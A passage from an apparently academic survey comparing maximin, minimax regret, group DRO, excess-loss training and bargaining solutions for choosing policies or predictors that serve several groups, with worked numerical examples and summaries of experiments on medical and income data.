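Adding R changes the choice only under minimax regret, while adding a constant to all of B's utilities changes it only under maximin. Maximin switches to P once B's utilities rise by more than 1. The contrast remains when lotteries are allowed. With the original numbers, maximin selects P with probability 0.2 and Q with probability 0.8, whether or not R is available. After we add 5 to B's utilities, it selects P alone. Milnor's axioms of row adjunction and column linearity express the same contrast.

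A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids dependence on utility levels and on the menu of policies, but it gives no special protection to the worst-off group. The theorem that Hall and colleagues report leaves little room for a better rule, so a designer who wants to protect that group has to accept some dependence on one or the other.

Each kind of dependence lets the groups manipulate the choice in a different way. B's advocates can propose R under minimax regret, or understate B's utility by the same amount for every policy under maximin. If B really gets 11 from P and 13 from Q, reporting 6 and 8 moves the maximin choice from P to Q, and B gains 2. The same lie doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, because subtracting a constant from all of B's utilities leaves B's regrets unchanged.

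### The best case for each rule

Maximin is most attractive when one group is much worse off than another. If B's utilities were 5 lower, P would give A 10 and B 1, while Q would give A 7 and B 3. Without R, minimax regret picks P, because A gets 3 less under Q than under P, while B gets only 2 less under P than under Q. Maximin picks Q. If the numbers measure how well off people are, it is hard to explain to B why avoiding A's loss should take priority when A would still have 7.

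B's regret is small here because no available policy does much for B. A group can be badly off under every policy and still have almost no regret, perhaps because nobody has tried to design a policy that suits it. Under maximin, a group's claim depends only on what it gets, so proposals that the designer rejects don't strengthen or weaken that claim.

Minimax regret has its best case when a group does badly whatever the designer chooses. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner who faces one disastrous scenario in which every decision is costly. If the planner minimises the largest cost, the decision that is least bad in the disaster wins, even if it makes almost no difference there and gives up large savings everywhere else. Here is the same problem with three groups:

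| Policy | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| W | 4 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6 |

Maximin picks W, which gives C another 0.1 and costs A 6 and B 3. Minimax regret picks V.

Anderson and Zachary's practical example is about how much electricity generating capacity Britain should build. In some scenarios the country also has to pay for a hydrogen network to heat homes. That cost is the same however much generating capacity the planners choose, but under minimax cost it could still make the hydrogen scenarios the worst case, so that they determine the choice. Such costs, which are often hard to estimate, do not affect the choice under minimax regret.

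V and W make a good case against giving the worst-off group absolute priority. They don't show that its priority should depend on the menu. A designer could instead choose the policy that minimises

$$\sum_g e^{-k\,u_g(x)}, \qquad k > 0,$$

under which a gain counts for more the worse off the group is. As Anderson and Zachary point out for a single planner, this kind of rule approaches maximin as $k$ grows. With $k = 0.5$ it picks V, and with $k = 1$ it picks W. It scores each policy on its own, so adding R could never change its choice between P and Q. But the designer has to choose $k$ and still has to know the groups' utility levels.

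Anderson and Zachary also compared minimax cost, which is maximin applied to costs, with minimax regret on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options. They drew the six costs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost of the chosen option was 12/35, or about 0.343, under minimax cost, and about 0.329 in simulation under minimax regret.

This is very weak evidence about which rule is better. The gap is only about 4%, and neither rule is designed to minimise average cost. Always taking the option with the lowest total would bring the average down to 0.325. Minimax cost minimises the higher of the two costs, which averages 16/35, or about 0.457, under its choices, the lowest any rule can achieve. Minimax regret probably did well on average cost because, with only two scenarios or two groups, it chooses much as a rule that minimises the total would.

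### Worst-group loss and excess loss

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they train one model for several groups. A model's *loss* on a group, $L_g(f)$, is a measure of how badly it predicts that group's outcomes. Minimising the highest loss is therefore maximin with the signs reversed. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, chooses the model $f$ that solves

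$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f).$$

The name comes from a worry that the distribution of the data, meaning its mix of groups, may change after training. For any model, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so guarding against every mix means minimising the highest group loss.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, credit the version with a finite list of groups to Sagawa and colleagues (2020). They also explain its weakness, which is that one very noisy group can dominate the maximum, so that training largely overlooks the others. In 2022 Agarwal and Zhang responded by subtracting $L_g^*$, the lowest loss that any model in the chosen class could achieve for group $g$:

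$$\min_f \max_g \big(L_g(f) - L_g^*\big).$$

The difference is the group's *excess loss*, which is the same as its regret when the menu contains every model in the class. Agarwal and Zhang called their method minimax regret optimisation, and the 2023 paper renamed it minimax excess risk optimisation to avoid confusion with regret in online learning. A similar idea had already appeared in language modelling. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Oren and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the loss in 2019 because some topics are harder to predict than others.

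Mo and colleagues show how noise takes over group DRO in linear regression. In the simplest case there is one predictor, scaled to have the same variance of 1 in every group. If $\beta_g$ is the best slope for group $g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ is the error that remains even with that slope, a model with slope $\theta$ has loss

$$L_g(\theta) = (\theta - \beta_g)^2 + \sigma_g^2.$$

The first term is the excess loss, and the second is the same for every model. Suppose the best slope is 0 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, and group 1's remaining error is 1.

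| Remaining error in group 2 | Method | Slope | Losses of groups 1 and 2 | Excess losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | Group DRO | 2 | 5, 6 | 4, 0 |
| 6 | Minimax excess loss | 1 | 2, 7 | 1, 1 |

Making group 2's outcomes noisier adds 5 to its loss under every model, much as we added 5 to B's utilities. Group DRO then picks group 2's best coefficients and gives group 1 no weight. Mo and colleagues prove that minimising the largest excess loss never picks one group's best coefficients unless all the groups share them. When the predictors vary in the same way in every group, this method picks the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains every group's best coefficients. The groups whose coefficients lie on the edge of that ellipsoid still determine the answer, but the noisiest group has no special influence.

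A defender of maximin could accept the middle row of the table. Group DRO has lowered group 2's loss from 7 to 6, which is still higher than group 1's. The gain to the worst-off group isn't trivial, so this is more like the case where B has very little than the case of V and W. This argument depends on whether a high loss means that people are badly off or only that their outcomes are hard to predict.

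### Estimating the best attainable loss

Group DRO uses only the losses of the model being trained. Minimising excess loss also requires $L_g^*$ for every group, which nobody knows in advance. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a complete model-fitting problem at every step, which is very slow with large samples.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues first describe a simpler method in three stages. With $m$ groups, the designer

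1. trains a separate model for each group, using $T$ observations per group;
2. draws another $T$ observations from each group and measures the separate model's average loss on them, as an estimate of $L_g^*$;
3. subtracts these estimates and trains the shared model on a further $T$ observations per group.

If losses are bounded and each group's average loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, then with high probability the largest error in the estimated best losses and the error of the final model are both of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. Group DRO's error shrinks at the same rate, so under these assumptions estimating the benchmarks multiplies the data required by a constant factor. Another version of the method updates the separate models and the shared model together, so the designer can stop at any time.

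Real groups may be too small for this, and the best type of model may differ between them. Konti and colleagues split each group's patients into five parts. They use four parts to choose among 14 candidates and train the winner, then measure its loss on the fifth. They repeat this with each part set aside in turn and average the results. Scoring the winner on separate patients avoids the upward bias in regret that comes from taking the best of several noisy estimates.

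The separate scoring creates a smaller bias in the other direction. A model trained on a limited sample is rarely the best possible, so its loss tends to be higher than $L_g^*$, which makes the group's excess loss look too small. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract a margin that is larger when the estimate is less certain.

They also prove that what matters is how much the errors differ between groups. Let $\delta_g$ be the error in the estimate for group $g$. The model that minimises the largest estimated excess loss has a largest true excess loss that is at most

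$$\max_g \delta_g - \min_g \delta_g$$

above the minimum. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, all the excess losses fall by 0.1 and the choice doesn't change. If one estimate is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low, the largest excess loss can end up as much as 0.2 above the minimum.

The margins can create differences in estimated regret between groups. In data from four cardiology hospitals, the margin lowers the estimated best loss by about 0.16 for the 123 Swiss patients and by about 0.08 for the 303 Cleveland patients. The margin therefore adds about 0.08 more to the Swiss patients' estimated regret than to the Cleveland patients', because the Swiss estimate is less certain.

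### What the experiments found

Mo and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 1,000 observations each and tested the resulting models on 10,000 new groups. When every group was equally noisy, group DRO and minimax regret produced the same model. As the noise became more unequal, the largest regret rose substantially under group DRO but remained stable under minimax regret. They also measured outcomes such as the largest loss and the average loss, and each method did best, or nearly so, on the measure it was built to optimise. The simulation therefore confirms that the methods differ, but it doesn't establish which measure a designer should care about.

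Their real data cover 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 centres, each with 210 to 1,255 patients. The models predict the time until the transplant fails or the patient dies. On the original data, group DRO, minimax regret and two other methods had similar largest regrets, and pooling all the patients did slightly better than the rest. Group DRO fell clearly behind only after the researchers added noise to one centre's outcomes. So in the original data, the centres did not differ enough in noise for the choice between loss and regret to matter much.

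In some problems regret is easier to estimate than loss. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2026) uses studies from several sites to predict how much a treatment will help people with given characteristics. The squared error of a prediction depends on its distance from the true average effect for such people and on how much individual effects vary around that average. This variation generally can't be estimated, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. It remains in the loss, so the loss generally can't be estimated either, but it cancels out of regret.

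They therefore didn't test worst-group loss. In 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10 sites and usually 5,000 people in total, they compared minimax regret with two other methods. One pooled all the data, and the other maximised the smallest improvement over a model that predicts no effect. The latter measures gains from a fixed starting point, as the egalitarian solution in bargaining theory does. Minimax regret had the smallest error at the worst site, though it sometimes did slightly worse than the others at less extreme sites. The pooled model did particularly badly when one site had ten times as many people as each of the others. These results favour minimax regret over pooling but aren't evidence against maximin.

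The most direct comparison comes from Konti and colleagues, who trained the same kind of model both ways on three medical datasets. The first is a US health survey of 17,005 adults, with three groups defined by how much of the assessment people completed. The second covers 920 patients at the four cardiology hospitals. The third has 128,680 breast-exam records, with six groups defined by which images were available. Each figure is an average over ten random seeds, and lower is better.

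| Data | Largest loss, group DRO | Largest loss, trained on excess | Largest excess loss, group DRO | Largest excess loss, trained on excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Heart disease | 0.589 | 0.558 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| Breast exams | 1.049 | 1.057 | 0.177 | 0.165 |

The differences are small in the health survey and the breast exams, and Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for them. In the heart data, each method did better on the measure that the other is designed to optimize. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates of the small hospitals' best losses. The reported excess losses of 0.197 and 0.276 are also doubtful because they are calculated from the same estimates.

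They then used entirely different information about patients in each of the three health survey groups, chosen to make the groups' best attainable losses differ more. The largest excess loss was 0.278 with their full method, which also trains the model to represent patients from different groups similarly, and 0.284 with the next best variant.

Excess loss had a clear advantage only in simulations where Konti and colleagues knew each group's best attainable loss and had deliberately made those losses very different. In one, the groups had 4,000, 1,000, 250 and 100 patients. The largest group had only very noisy tests, and its best attainable loss was 1.01, barely below the 1.10 that comes from guessing. The smallest group had the best information and could reach 0.15. Group DRO concentrated on the largest group, which had the highest loss but almost no room for improvement. The largest group's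 loss ended up 0.02 above its best, and the smallest group's ended up 0.51 above. Training on excess loss reduced the largest excess to 0.39 on average over six runs, although the results varied a lot between runs.

The advantage almost disappeared when the groups had 20,000, 2,000, 200 and 30 patients. The smallest group had so little data that both its loss and its excess loss were the highest, so both methods concentrated on it. The largest excess loss was 0.67 under group DRO and 0.65 under the alternative. Using excess loss therefore helps when the group with the highest loss isn't the one furthest from its best loss, provided the estimates of the best losses are accurate enough to show this.

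All the simulated patients come from the same population, and the groups differ only in which tests the hospital recorded. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests for the same patients can never raise the best attainable loss, as long as the model is free to ignore the extra tests. The largest group in the first simulation had two of the four tests. With all four, its best loss would have been 0.15, the same as the smallest group's. Its loss under group DRO was about 1.03, which is 0.02 above its best with two tests but 0.88 above its best with four. Judged by regret, this group therefore has almost no claim to priority if the recorded tests are fixed, but by far the strongest claim if ordering more tests counts as an available policy.

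## How it compares with egalitarian and other bargaining solutions

Minimax regret measures how far each group falls below its benchmark, whereas bargaining theory usually measures how much each party gains over what it would get without an agreement. The theory began with a 1950 article by John Nash, and Kıbrıs (2008) surveys it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. A *bargaining problem* consists of the set of utility combinations that the parties can reach by agreeing and the *fallback point*, which is what they get otherwise. The set is convex because the parties can agree on a lottery. They can also throw utility away, as long as nobody falls below the fallback. A *solution* is a rule that picks one combination from the set in every such problem.

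Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to predict what negotiators will do and using it to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would. Only the second use fits a designer choosing a policy for user groups. In a negotiation, any party can bring about the fallback by refusing to agree, but user groups usually have no veto. The designer therefore must choose the fallback, which could be the existing system or no system at all. In the examples below, the fallback gives every group a payoff of 0 unless stated otherwise.

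### Four solutions

Let $d_g$ be group $g$'s fallback utility and $b_g$ its benchmark.

- The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, makes every group's gain $u_g - d_g$ equal and as large as possible.
- The *equal-loss solution*, from Chun (1988), in *The equal-loss principle for bargaining problems*, makes every group's regret $b_g - u_g$ equal and as small as possible.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* of 1975 gives every group the same fraction of its largest possible gain, $(u_g - d_g)/(b_g - d_g)$, and makes that fraction as large as possible.
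- The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the groups' gains.

With P and Q available, the best lotteries satisfy $2u_A + 3u_B = 38$. The egalitarian solution sets $u_A = u_B$, which gives each group 7.6. Equal loss sets $10 - u_A = 8 - u_B$, which gives (8.8, 6.8). Kalai-Smorodinsky sets $u_A/10 = u_B/8$. Adding R creates a second segment of the frontier, consisting of mixtures of Q and R, and raises B's benchmark from 8 to 11.

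| Solution | Utilities of A and B without R | Utilities of A and B with R |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 7.6, 7.6 | 7.6, 7.6 |
| Nash | 9.5, 6.33 | 9.5, 6.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8.64, 6.91 | 7.17, 7.89 |
| Equal loss | 8.8, 6.8 | 7, 8 |

The egalitarian and Nash solutions don't depend on the benchmarks, so adding R doesn't change either solution. Under the other two, adding R makes A worse off and B better off, even though R is never used. The same split appears if the designer can't randomise. The product of gains is higher for P than for Q with or without R, while the smallest fraction of a benchmark is higher for P without R and for Q with it. *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys versions of the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions for menus without randomisation.

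The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is closely related to minimax regret. It gives each group the same fraction of its possible gain, so each group also loses the same fraction, as García Segarra and Ginés Vilar point out in *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution*. With two groups, the solution therefore minimises the largest regret when each regret is measured as a share of the group's possible gain.

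Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, treats equal gains and equal losses as competing ideas of fairness. He asks for a solution that gives each party at least the smaller of the amounts it would get under equal gains and under equal losses. In the table, Kalai-Smorodinsky does this in both cases, but without R the Nash solution gives B 6.33, less than the 6.8 B gets under equal losses. Rachmilevitch proves that for two parties Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only solution that meets this requirement and doesn't depend on the units of utility; for three or more parties, no solution does both.

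### When minimax regret gives equal losses

With two groups and a convex menu, minimax regret and equal loss always select the same policy. As the designer moves along the frontier from A's favourite policy to B's, A's regret rises from zero and B's falls to zero, so at some point the two are equal. Any policy with a smaller maximum regret would have to be better for both groups, which is impossible because the equal-regret policy is on the frontier.

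With three groups, minimising the largest regret does not always equalise the groups' losses. Suppose one policy gives the groups (1, 0, 1) and another gives them (0, 1, 1). An even lottery between them gives (½, ½, 1), so the regrets are ½, ½ and 0. No policy has a smaller largest regret. To equalise the losses, the designer would have to take ½ from the third group without benefiting the other two.

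If the designer can throw utility away without limit, the equal-loss outcome minimizes the largest regret. Any policy whose largest regret is $t$ leaves each group with at least $b_g - t$, and the designer can then lower each group's utility to exactly that level. But another policy with the same largest regret may be better for some groups and worse for none. Minimax regret would choose that policy instead if ties were broken by admissibility, which is Savage's rule.

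An equal loss can also take a group below its fallback. In *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (1992), Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil raise this as a flaw in Chun's solution, and note that the solution is a selection from Yu's solutions when the flaw is absent. In *Individually rational equal loss principle for bargaining problems* (1992), they modify Chun's solution so that no group falls below its fallback.

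### Axioms for each solution

The theorems about these solutions are about several parties from the start, so they need no translation from states to groups. All four solutions satisfy symmetry, which here means that parties in identical positions get identical amounts, and at least a weak form of Pareto optimality, under which no other option is better for everyone. These further axioms single out each solution when there are two parties:

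| Solution | Further axioms |
|---|---|
| Nash | Scale invariance and IIA |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Scale invariance and individual monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | Translation invariance and strong monotonicity |
| Equal loss | Translation invariance and monotonicity for a fixed ideal point |

*Scale invariance* means that changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change which agreement the solution picks. *Translation invariance* requires this only for the zero. Both assume that the fallback changes in the same way. IIA here means choice consistency. The monotonicity axioms restrict who may lose when the menu grows. Under *strong monotonicity*, nobody may lose. Under *individual monotonicity*, a party may lose only if some other party's benchmark changes. Under the equal-loss axiom, nobody may lose if all the benchmarks stay the same.

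The proof for equal loss uses the same trick as Stoye's proof for minimax regret. By translation invariance, we can shift the utilities until both benchmarks equal some number $b$. The equal-loss outcome is then $(k, k)$ for some $k$. We then take a smaller, symmetric menu that contains $(k, k)$ and has the same benchmarks. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution must choose $(k, k)$ there. Restoring the rest of the menu doesn't change the benchmarks, so neither party may lose, and they can't both gain because $(k, k)$ is on the frontier. The proof for Kalai-Smorodinsky is the same except that it rescales the utilities instead of shifting them.

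Rachmilevitch (2017), in *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions*, gives another characterisation for two parties, using Pareto optimality, symmetry, monotonicity when the ideal point and fallback are fixed, and *concavity*. Concavity requires that if the parties don't yet know which of two menus they will face, agreeing now is at least as good for each of them, on average, as waiting to find out.

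For example, suppose a fair coin decides the menu. On heads, the designer can divide 10 units of utility between A and B in any way. On tails, the only policy gives A 10 and B 2. If the designer waits for the toss and then equalises losses, the groups get (5, 5) on heads and (10, 2) on tails, an average of (7.5, 3.5). Before the toss, the expected benchmarks are 10 and 6, and equalising losses again gives (7.5, 3.5). Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, waiting also gives (7.5, 3.5), but deciding in advance gives about (6.9, 4.1), so A would rather wait. Stoye's independence axiom covers cases like this, where the second menu contains a single policy. Preferring fractions to absolute amounts therefore has the drawback of making the result depend on when the designer decides.

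### What a larger menu can do to a group

When R becomes available, A loses 1.8 under the equal-loss solution and about 1.5 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither loss violates individual monotonicity, because B's benchmark has risen and the axiom then requires only that B not end up worse off.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, list minimax regret as failing individual monotonicity. This is wrong for two groups and a convex menu. Suppose new policies raise B's benchmark but not A's, and B ends up with less than before. Then B's regret has risen. A's regret equals B's, so it has risen too, which means A also has less than before. But the old outcome is still available and is better for both groups, so minimax regret would not have chosen the new one. Kıbrıs, too, lists Yu's rules for finite $p$ above 1 as individually monotonic. The two-group result is the convex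 version of the earlier finding that B's advocates can safely propose policies like R.

IIA gives no such protection. Suppose someone proposes a policy H that gives A 9 and B 7.5. H is a better compromise than any mixture of P and Q, and it leaves the benchmarks at 10 and 8.

| Solution | P and Q | P, Q and H |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 7.6, 7.6 | 7.8, 7.8 |
| Nash | 9.5, 6.33 | 9, 7.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8.64, 6.91 | 9.13, 7.30 |
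| Equal loss | 8.8, 6.8 | 9.2, 7.2 |

Both groups gain under every solution except Nash's, which adopts H and leaves A worse off. This is consistent with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because H is adopted, so it isn't irrelevant. A designer may therefore worry about two different problems. An unused policy can change the choice, and improving the available policies can leave a group worse off. The Nash solution prevents the first problem, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution prevents the second when the benchmarks stay fixed.

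The egalitarian solution prevents both. The old equal gain is still available on a larger menu, so the new equal gain is at least as large, and everyone receives it. But this guarantee depends on discarding utility. Suppose P is the only policy. Equal gains would be (6, 6), which discards 4 of the 10 units A could have. If Q is then added, both groups rise to 7.6. A designer who refused to discard utility would give A the full 10 at first, and A would lose 2.4 when Q was added. A sensible developer wouldn't make a system worse for A just to keep it equal with B, so in practice the egalitarian solution doesn't guarantee that a larger menu hurts nobody.

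Monotonicity is also not always a natural requirement. Sprumont notes in *On relative egalitarianism*, drawing on the economist John Roemer, that the set of possible utilities can grow because people's preferences have changed, even when there are no new options. It is then unclear why everyone should get a higher utility. For user groups, the axiom makes sense only when the designer has added policies and the groups' utility functions have stayed the same.

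Economists have long doubted IIA as well. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls Nash's misgivings about it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the deleted options may be mostly ones that favour one party, which seems to call for an adjustment. Thomson calls the axiom "contraction independence" so that the name doesn't assume the deleted options are irrelevant. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes a similar criticism and applies the axiom only when the parties' maximum utilities stay the same. This restriction resembles INA, under which an unused policy also matters only through the benchmarks.

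These criticisms explain why a negotiator who loses good options might get less, having less to bargain with. But a designer doesn't have to reproduce bargaining power. If R is no longer available, B's advocates can't point to it, but B still needs at least as much from the system as before.

### Units and fallbacks

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, groups bargaining solutions by what the utility numbers mean in each. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the numbers only represent each party's preferences over outcomes and lotteries, while in the egalitarian, equal-loss and total-utility solutions they measure something real, such as willingness to pay.

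When P and Q are available, doubling B's utilities lowers the probability of P from 0.6 to 0.43 under equal loss. Under the egalitarian solution, the probability rises from 0.2 to 1, because B now seems well off. It stays at 0.55 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.83 under Nash. A developer who can't tell whether one group cares more or only answers more consistently has a good reason to prefer solutions like the last two, which don't depend on how each group's utilities are scaled.

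But those solutions need a fallback, and its position matters. If A's fallback rises from 0 to 4, Kalai-Smorodinsky moves from (8.64, 6.91) to (9, 6.67), and the egalitarian and Nash solutions move to P. Equal loss stays at (8.8, 6.8). A group therefore benefits from a good fallback under three of the four solutions. If the fallback is the existing system, a group already favoured by that system keeps its advantage and shares in the further gains.

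### A group with little at stake

Suppose three groups can gain at most 10, 10 and 1 respectively. No group can fall below zero, and the frontier is

$$\frac{u_A}{10} + \frac{u_B}{10} + u_C = 1.$$

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Egalitarian | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Minimax regret gives C nothing. A and B can share at most 10 between them, so one of them must lose at least 5, while C can lose at most 1 without falling below its fallback. Equal losses would be 5 each, which would put C at −4, below that fallback. With a linear frontier, C receives nothing unless its largest possible gain exceeds 5.

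There is a good case for ignoring C here. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives C a third of a unit, and A and B together lose 3.33 as a result. If C could gain only 0.01, Kalai-Smorodinsky would still give it a third of that, and A and B would lose just as much. The egalitarian solution would be even worse, because it would hold A and B below 0.01 as well. A rule that uses comparable units can account for how little C has to lose. Minimax regret had the same advantage over maximin when maximin gave up large benefits to help one group by 0.1.

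Minimax regret gives no weight to C, even when helping it would take very little from A and B. Suppose there are a hundred groups like C. One policy gives A and B 5 each and the small groups nothing. Another gives A and B 4.9 each and every small group the full 1 it could gain. A and B each still have a benchmark of 10, because other policies favour one of them alone. The largest regret is 5 under the first policy and 5.1 under the second, so minimax regret picks the first, which gives A and B 0.1 more each and the small groups 100 less in total.

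Ignoring C is the right result in the three-group example, but minimax regret reaches it for a bad reason. It ignores C because another group's loss is larger, without comparing C's loss with what other groups would lose if C were helped. A weighted sum would also give C nothing in this example, but it would help the hundred groups in the second.

The result also depends heavily on the units. If C's advocates multiply its utilities by ten, its benchmark rises to 10, and minimax regret gives it a third of its possible gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores units, which removes the temptation to inflate utilities this way. But it also treats a group with little at stake the same as one whose utilities are just measured on a smaller scale.

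Using fractions doesn't by itself guarantee C a share. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, defends adding the fractions instead of equalising them. On this frontier the fractions always add up to 1, so under that rule giving C everything is as good as giving it nothing. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, characterise a solution that first gives each of $n$ parties $1/n$ of its benchmark and then divides the remainder equally. Here the first step uses up everything, so C gets a third of its benchmark. This solution still depends on the menu, since adding R to P and Q moves the result from (8.2, 7.2) to (7.3, 7.8).

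### Measuring from the worst option

Sprumont's relative egalitarianism scores each group's utility from 0 to 1 and applies lexicographic maximin to the scores. Each group's worst option is its zero, so the method does not need a separate fallback.

Its axiom of Preference for Compromise applies when groups disagree about which of two policies is better. If every group ranks a third policy between the two, and strictly above the one it likes less, society should rank the third at least as high as whichever of the two it ranks lower. Minimax regret also satisfies this axiom, because every group has less regret under the compromise than under the policy it likes less. A total-utility rule can fail it. The axiom is demanding because the compromise may be only slightly better than each group's worse option. For example, if two policies give two groups utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10) and society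 ranks them equally, it must rank a policy that gives (0.1, 0.1) at least as high as either.

Sprumont uses compromise to explain why a ranking may depend on the menu. In his example, one person prefers $a$ to $b$ and the other prefers $b$ to $a$, so society is indifferent. When a third option $c$ is added, the first person ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$ and the second ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. Option $b$ is now a compromise between two extremes, which gives society a reason to prefer it to $a$. The groups in the opening example rank P, Q and R in the same pattern, with Q in the middle, so the argument explains why Q might become more attractive when R is added. But when the designer already knows how much P and Q are worth to each group, it is harder to see why being in the middle should count as an extra merit.

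Under Independence of Inessential Expansions, adding options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones if everyone's best and worst options stay the same. Adding policy H to P and Q meets this condition, but adding R doesn't, because R becomes B's best option and A's worst. Sprumont defends the axiom mainly as a practical convenience and doesn't claim that it has a compelling ethical basis.

On the menu of P and Q, the rule gives (8.5, 7). Adding R moves it to about (5.74, 8.63), so A loses far more than under the other rules. R hurts A in two ways. It raises B's best outcome, so B looks deprived, and it lowers A's worst from 7 to 1, so A looks well served by Q. The rule even gives R a probability of about 0.21. Kalai-Smorodinsky with a fixed fallback avoids the second effect.

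### Bargainers who minimise their own regret

So far, a designer has applied minimax regret to the groups. In *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty* (Peters and Bossert, 2001), the bargainers apply it themselves. They don't know which of several bargaining problems they will face, so each considers its own largest regret across those problems. A solution is efficient if no other set of agreements would lower one bargainer's largest regret without raising another's.

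Suppose that in each of two possible problems the bargainers' regrets must add up to at least 5. A solution that gives regrets of 1 and 4 in the first problem and 4 and 1 in the second leaves each bargainer with a largest regret of 4. Splitting the loss evenly in both problems would reduce each bargainer's largest regret to 2.5. Equal loss leaves no room for such a joint improvement, because both bargainers have their largest regret in the same problem, where neither can do better without the other doing worse.

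Peters and Bossert show that for two bargainers, the efficient solutions follow a monotone path down from the ideal point, such as the equal-loss line. For more than two, only dictatorial solutions are efficient. Peters and Bossert recover other solutions by making the bargainers' regret scale covariant, so that it adjusts to changes of units. The result matters when a designer is unsure how much each policy is worth to the groups. If three or more groups each judge a procedure by their own worst regret in absolute units, no procedure that shares power among them is efficient in this sense.

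### Training predictors by relative improvement

Han and colleagues apply bargaining theory to a single predictor that serves several groups. The fallback is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. A group's *relative improvement* is the reduction in its loss from that baseline, divided by the largest reduction that any available predictor could achieve for it. They train the predictor to maximise the lowest relative improvement among the groups. With two groups, this is exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

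The theory applies only if the set of achievable losses behaves like a convex one. Han and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is a convex function of the parameters and the set of possible parameters is closed, bounded and convex. Averaging the parameters of several models then does at least as well for every group as a lottery over the models, so the designer doesn't need to randomise. These conditions cover linear and logistic regression. Extending the theory to heavily overparameterised models is an open problem.

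Their main example predicts the logarithm of income from age for full-time workers in North Dakota, using the 2018 American Community Survey. Age is about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieves 82% of the possible improvement for the non-white group and −74% for the white group, leaving the white group worse off than under the baseline. Maximin relative improvement achieves 57% for both groups.

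The negative figure represents a fairly small loss, because the white group can gain only about 10 units of accuracy for every 100 the non-white group can gain. On that scale, minimax regret gives the non-white group 82 and the white group −7.4, while relative improvement gives them 57 and 5.7. Minimax regret has the higher total if the two groups count equally. If each person counts equally, relative improvement does better once white workers make up more than about two thirds of the workforce, as they do in North Dakota. It does better there mainly because the group with little at stake is so large, and neither rule takes group size into account.

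Unequal stakes are common in these data. Han and colleagues compared two groups in each of 400 cases, covering 50 states, two ways of grouping workers (by sex or by race) and four single features. One group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 26% of cases, and the two were within 25% of each other in only 27%. The gap usually narrows when a model uses all four features, but in North Dakota the white group's possible improvement is still about a third of the non-white group's.

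Relative improvement also guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available predictors. This is because the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero. Minimax regret does not guarantee this, even for two groups. That may seem to conflict with a standard result, which García Segarra and Ginés Vilar repeat, that equal losses never take either of two parties below the fallback.

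Minimax regret and the bargaining solutions use different benchmarks. In an example with one predictor, each group's excess loss is the squared distance between the model's slope and that group's best slope. The best slopes are 1 and 4, and the baseline slope is 0.

| Rule | Slope | Gain of group 1 over the baseline | Gain of group 2 over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 2.5 | −1.25 | 13.75 |
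| Minimax regret, restricted benchmarks | 1.83 | 0.31 | 11.31 |
| Maximin relative improvement | 1.6 | 0.64 | 10.24 |

Group 2's benchmark in the first row comes from a slope of 4, which would make group 1 much worse off than the baseline. When Kıbrıs defines the highest payoff each party can get, he counts only agreements that leave everyone at or above the fallback. Under that restriction, the slope can't exceed 2, so group 2's largest possible gain falls from 16 to 12, and minimax regret no longer harms group 1. A designer who wants to avoid harm can therefore keep absolute regret and count only policies that leave no group below the baseline.

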